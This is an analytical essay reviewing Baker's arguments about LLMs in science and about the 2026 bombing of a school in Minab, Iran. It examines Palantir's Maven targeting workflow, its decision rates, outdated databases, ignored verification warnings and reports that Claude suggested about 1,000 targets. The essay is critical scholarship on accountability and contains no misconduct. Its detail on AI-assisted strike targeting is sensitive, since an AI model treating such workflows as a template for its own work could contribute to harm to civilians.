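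Better evidence comes from a study in Nature by James Evans and colleagues, which Farrell discusses in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* (2026). The researchers classified more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences by whether they appeared to use AI. Scientists who used it published more, gathered more citations and won promotion sooner, but the AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics and were less connected to one another. Baker would expect this pattern, which involves the choice of research topics as well as measures such as citations. However, the results are correlations, and the study covered machine learning in general without trying to detect the use of LLMs.

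Farrell, like Baker, thinks LLMs mostly make old problems worse, but explains why more fully. When one kind of paper gets through peer review, other researchers copy it, and it becomes a genre. LLMs are very good at reproducing genres. The Stanford political scientist Andy Hall suggested that one academic using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could write thousands of empirical papers a year. The next day Hall published an automated replication of one of his own papers. A reader of Farrell's article replied that the instructions were longer than the paper, so Hall had already done much of the thinking.

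The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, put much more of the blame on the technology. They argue that AI systems, by design, erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including universities, the free press and the rule of law.

Baker, by contrast, compares LLMs to a normally benign pathogen that seriously harms a patient with a weak immune system. The comparison implies that a healthy institution could use them safely, but Baker mentions only "local pockets" of better use and doesn't describe any. Hartzog and Silbey identify a way even a healthy institution could suffer. If junior researchers take their questions to a chatbot instead of a colleague, they may never learn the judgement that colleagues pass on, regardless of what the university measures.

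Researchers could test the two views by comparing two kinds of departments: those that hire by counting papers and those that hire by reading a few papers closely. Hartzog and Silbey would have the better explanation if LLMs did similar damage in both, and Baker would have the better one if the damage appeared mainly in the departments that count papers.

### When AI solves the problem

Farrell fears that LLMs will narrow science, partly because he judged them in early 2026 to be "remarkably poor at generating usefully novel outputs". Baker's use of the word "intensifier" is also partly a claim about what the tools can do, because a tool that writes passable papers will affect science differently from one that solves its hardest problems.

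Mathematics is the hardest case for Baker's argument that "What can AI do?" is the wrong question. When an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check each step, so the result holds whether or not a journal publishes it or a university rewards it. A proof that settles a famous problem also contributes much more than another paper of a familiar kind.

Baker's question matters even here, because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, not only know that it is. When people solve a famous problem, they usually have to develop new ideas that others can learn from, so the solution is a fairly good sign of understanding. But a proof from an AI system can be correct before anybody understands it.

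If universities or companies reward only the solution, solving problems becomes the goal and understanding no longer counts. This is close to what Merton meant by goal displacement, but here the capability of the technology helps to cause it. Mathematicians and the institutions that employ them have to decide how much credit a proof deserves when it solves a problem without adding to understanding, because a proof checker can't determine that.

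## What did Baker argue about the bombing of the school in Iran?

In *Kill Chain*, published in Artificial Bureaucracy within four weeks of the bombing, Baker argued, as he had about science, that people were asking about the AI when they should have been asking about the institution using it.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The war began on 28 February, and staff were already phoning parents to collect their children when a missile hit the school late that morning. A second missile followed less than a minute later, according to a teacher who survived.

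Baker's figure of 175 to 180 dead matches the early reports, but later counts are lower. On 9 April Minab's prosecutor reduced the Iranian total from 168 to 156. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Baker also wrote that most of the dead were girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the 120 pupils killed.

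The main argument of the Guardian version of 26 March, as Longreads summarised it, is the same as the newsletter's. The Guardian headline is about AI getting the blame, whereas Baker blamed "automated bureaucratic machinery" in the newsletter's subtitle. He kept a passage on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, with light edits, and seems to have added the historian David Noble, since Sophia Goodfriend recalled at the Boston Review panel that he had cited Noble in The Guardian on automation as a tool of managers. In the newsletter, he made a similar point by drawing on Harry Braverman.

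### What investigators have found

In March, two US officials told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found a "targeting error". American forces had mistaken the school for part of the base, using old coordinates from another defence agency. President Trump had blamed Iran. By June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

The most severe official finding came on 17 September from a United Nations fact-finding mission. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports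 that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Baker's essay doesn't mention this. The finding could be consistent with the outdated records if officers had a tip about the base and an old plan that still included the school, but then the database would not be the only source of the mistake.

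Three days later Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the investigators listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. The headline mentions only AI. The Pentagon had not released the review, so this account depends on what officials told reporters.

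### Why Baker thought Claude was the wrong subject

According to Baker, the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as military years after it had been walled off from the base and become a school. That list went through Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence, builds target packages and moves them towards a strike. Yet members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the use of AI, and The New Yorker asked whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders in combat.

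Maven had once been the controversial system. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could handle. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's involvement, Google gave up the contract, and Palantir took over. Baker writes that by 2026 Maven had "sunk into the plumbing", meaning that it had become infrastructure that drew little attention.

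Baker borrows an idea from Morgan Ames's *The Charisma Machine* (2019), a study of the One Laptop per Child project, to explain why the argument moved to Claude. A charismatic technology draws attention, money and credit away from everything around it. The idea is broader than "hype", which covers only what promoters do, because critics who spend their time debunking a charismatic technology also keep it at the centre of the argument.

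Baker applies this to the vocabulary of the AI debate. Every argument had come to involve the terms "AI safety", "alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), "hallucination" and "stochastic parrots" (critics' name for LLMs that produce fluent text without understanding it). Baker thinks these terms limited what people could say and did not fit the older technology used in targeting well. A perfectly aligned LLM could still repeat a false entry from a military database.

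This complaint is fair to a debate over a chatbot's personality but less fair to AI safety as a whole. Safety engineers in any field ask who checks a machine's output and how much time they have, and Baker asks the same questions about Maven.

Baker also exaggerates in writing that "almost nobody" was asking the right question. On 8 March, *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, already argued that the AI debate was obscuring human blame. On 19 March, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarised a Semafor report that blamed human intelligence failures. Baker's explanation of how such an error could pass through an organisation and result in a strike was more original.

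### A thousand decisions an hour

Before Maven, operators worked across eight or nine systems and copied information between them by hand. Maven put these systems behind one interface. An operator turns a point on a map into a formal detection with three clicks, and the detection then moves through columns for each stage of the process. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer chooses from the list.

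The army tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which twenty soldiers handled the volume of targeting that had occupied about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds for each of twenty operators.

Baker uses this pace to explain why nobody discovered the school. It appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, but "at a thousand decisions an hour, nobody was going to" look it up.

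However, the figure is a goal from an exercise, and targeting in the war was much slower. Baker writes that American forces struck 6,000 targets in three weeks. The Decoder cites earlier reports of roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. The table shows how much time each pace would allow if twenty operators were on duty around the clock.

| Pace | Targets | Time between targets | Time each operator has per target |
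|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise goal | 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| First day in Iran | about 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First three weeks | 6,000 in total | 5 minutes | 101 minutes |

The real number of operators is unknown, and they may have worked in bursts or considered many targets that were never struck. Even so, a search for one address takes a minute or two. The building had also been on a target list for years, so officials could have checked it long before the war.

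Haste may still have contributed to the bombing, though as a choice by senior officials. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software.

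### The judgement that an organisation can't admit to

Baker's deeper explanation is the "bureaucratic double bind". An organisation that runs on formal procedure needs people to interpret the rules and notice when a case doesn't fit them. But if it admits that its results depend on their discretion, it loses the authority that comes from seeming to follow rules. Its staff therefore have to use judgement while appearing only to follow procedure.

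Suppose an analyst sees what could be a playground in a satellite picture of a military building. The form has no box for playgrounds, so the analyst holds the file back until the weekly meeting and asks a colleague for a newer picture. The records show only a four-day delay. A manager told to speed up the process may then abolish the meeting without knowing what people used it for.

Baker thinks Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes this mistake. In *The Technological Republic*, Karp admires bee swarms, which pass on information without weekly reports or meetings. Baker replies: "Karp thinks he is destroying bureaucracy. He is encoding it." The rules remain as columns on Maven's screen, but people have less opportunity to question them.

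Baker's best evidence for the value of delay is Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some of the shifts in the American-run air operations centre. They worked under tighter rules and reconsidered the risks before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant civilian damage. This comes close to a natural experiment, since both nationalities worked in the same centre during the same war. But Baker doesn't say how many strikes the British and Americans each approved, and the tighter rules may have kept the British from approving the most dangerous ones.

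The evidence that Maven removed such judgement is weaker. Baker writes that disagreements about targeting stopped, but he relies on product demonstrations and teaching material, which show how the designers want people to use the software. A unit may argue about targets in ways that never appear in a demonstration.

CNN's report also complicates Baker's claim that the result is a bureaucracy that "runs exactly as written". If CNN's sources are right, the written process included a warning, and senior officials used their discretion to override it and go faster. That supports Baker's criticism of speed, but it suggests that the problem was more about who had discretion and what they wanted than about discretion disappearing.

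### Two failures before Maven

Baker argues that the US military has tried for decades to shorten the kill chain and that every attempt "has produced the same failure". But two of the cases in the essay fail in rather different ways.

The first is Operation Igloo White, which began in the late 1960s and cost about a billion dollars a year. American forces scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route. Aircraft relayed their signals to IBM computers in Thailand, which predicted where convoys would be so that other aircraft could bomb them. The sensors picked up vibrations but couldn't distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of engines, herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical detectors.

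The US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. When reconnaissance flights couldn't find the wrecks, airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater".

Igloo White is good evidence that an organisation can fool itself when it judges its success by a system's own output. We can learn little about haste from it, because the campaign went on for years and the CIA had time to notice the discrepancy. In Minab, by contrast, the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press in a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

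The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a much closer parallel. Baker takes the story from *Information Technology and Military Power* by Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war. The NATO commander, General Wesley Clark, had demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA nominated only one, a Yugoslav government supply office. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. The building they chose was the embassy, 440 metres from the supply office.

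The State Department knew the embassy had moved, but the military's database still had the old location. Several reviews approved the target because each relied on the one before, which Lindsay calls "circular reporting". On the night of the strike an analyst phoned headquarters with doubts but could not name a specific risk to civilians. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists.

As in Minab, the bomb hit its intended location, but the information about the building was wrong. NATO made this error without Maven, with far more paperwork and enough time for several reviews. Such mistakes can therefore happen without speed, and slower reviews would not always prevent them.

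Suppose, for example, that three reviewers each have an even chance of catching a mistake. If they check independently, one mistake in eight gets past all three, but if they all rely on the same old database, half do, because they miss the same ones. Another week would help only if they used it to check other sources.

Speed can still add to the danger. If one target in a thousand is wrong, a military that strikes 6,000 targets instead of 600 should expect about six mistakes instead of fewer than one. A smaller staff working faster is also less likely to include someone who happens to know that the embassy has moved or the barracks is now a school.

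But better software might have helped in Minab. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others missed the note and that military systems didn't share information. Maven is meant to link such systems. A program could also compare every target with public maps in seconds. Baker objects that talk of better algorithms makes the bombing seem like a technical fault, and CNN's account of ignored alerts shows that such a remedy has limits, but neither point is a reason to omit the map check.

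### How much did LLMs matter?

Baker's strongest technical claim is that the language model "was never what mattered" in Maven. Computer vision finds objects in satellite images, and other software combines these with radar and drone footage. Palantir added LLMs only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer questions. Baker states that neither Claude nor any other LLM detects targets or matches weapons to them. The Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, which Baker takes as a sign that one model can easily replace another.

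Later reporting supports the emphasis on Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

The role of the LLM inside Maven is less clear. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This could be compatible with Baker's description if other software had found the sites and Claude selected or ranked them from existing records, though that would still be more than summarising documents.

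If Claude did draw up that list, it weakens Baker's position on his own terms. He objects to Maven because it cut the time and staff involved in targeting, so a component that could suggest 1,000 targets in a day would be an important part of the story, even if it were easy to replace.

This doesn't mean Claude chose the school. The building was on a target list long before Palantir added LLMs, and the reported reference to overreliance on AI isn't specific to Claude. Baker was right to reject the story that a chatbot picked the school by mistake, but he probably went too far in treating LLMs as irrelevant to how the war was fought.

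### Readers' replies and the Boston Review panel

The Guardian published two readers' letters in response, by Lawton and Mellor, under the title *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*. One agreed with Baker about the reflex to blame AI, but argued that the deeper problem is language, because the phrase "AI error" removes the human subject from the sentence. Baker makes a similar point at the end of *Kill Chain*, complaining that "decision" has come to mean a system's output. Baker wants to keep the older meaning, a choice somebody can be held accountable for, such as the choice to treat deliberation as a delay.

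Legal writers reached similar conclusions. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compared Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Both took place before Maven included LLMs. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives AI a larger role, arguing that it amplifies existing failures and makes them part of the institution. This argument fits the embassy case better than a claim that speed causes the errors.

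At the Boston Review panel on 5 May, the moderator, Lily Hu, raised the concern that critics who point out that military AI is inaccurate may seem to accept accurate killing. Baker answered that this is a problem only for criticism that "locates all of the action within the technology itself". An officer may be wrong to request a strike on a building even if the system hits it exactly. Baker wanted people to argue first about "whether this war is legal, whether it's moral", and complained that the discussion of Claude had displaced those questions.

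Goodfriend put more weight on technical detail. She said that Maven's anomaly-detection software makes many more errors in terrain unlike its training images, and that automation had changed the pace of war. She said Israel struck once every two minutes at the height of its bombing of Gaza, while Israel and the US together struck once every 77 seconds in Iran.

Baker's order of questions makes sense for the decision to go to war. Congress had not authorised the campaign, and no improvement to Maven could supply that authority. The order works less well for judging a particular strike, whose legality depends partly on what the attackers knew and how they checked it. The UN mission based its finding of recklessness on the failure to update intelligence and verify the target. To decide who was responsible for that failure, a court would need to know which warnings Maven displayed, who saw them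 and who could have stopped the strike.
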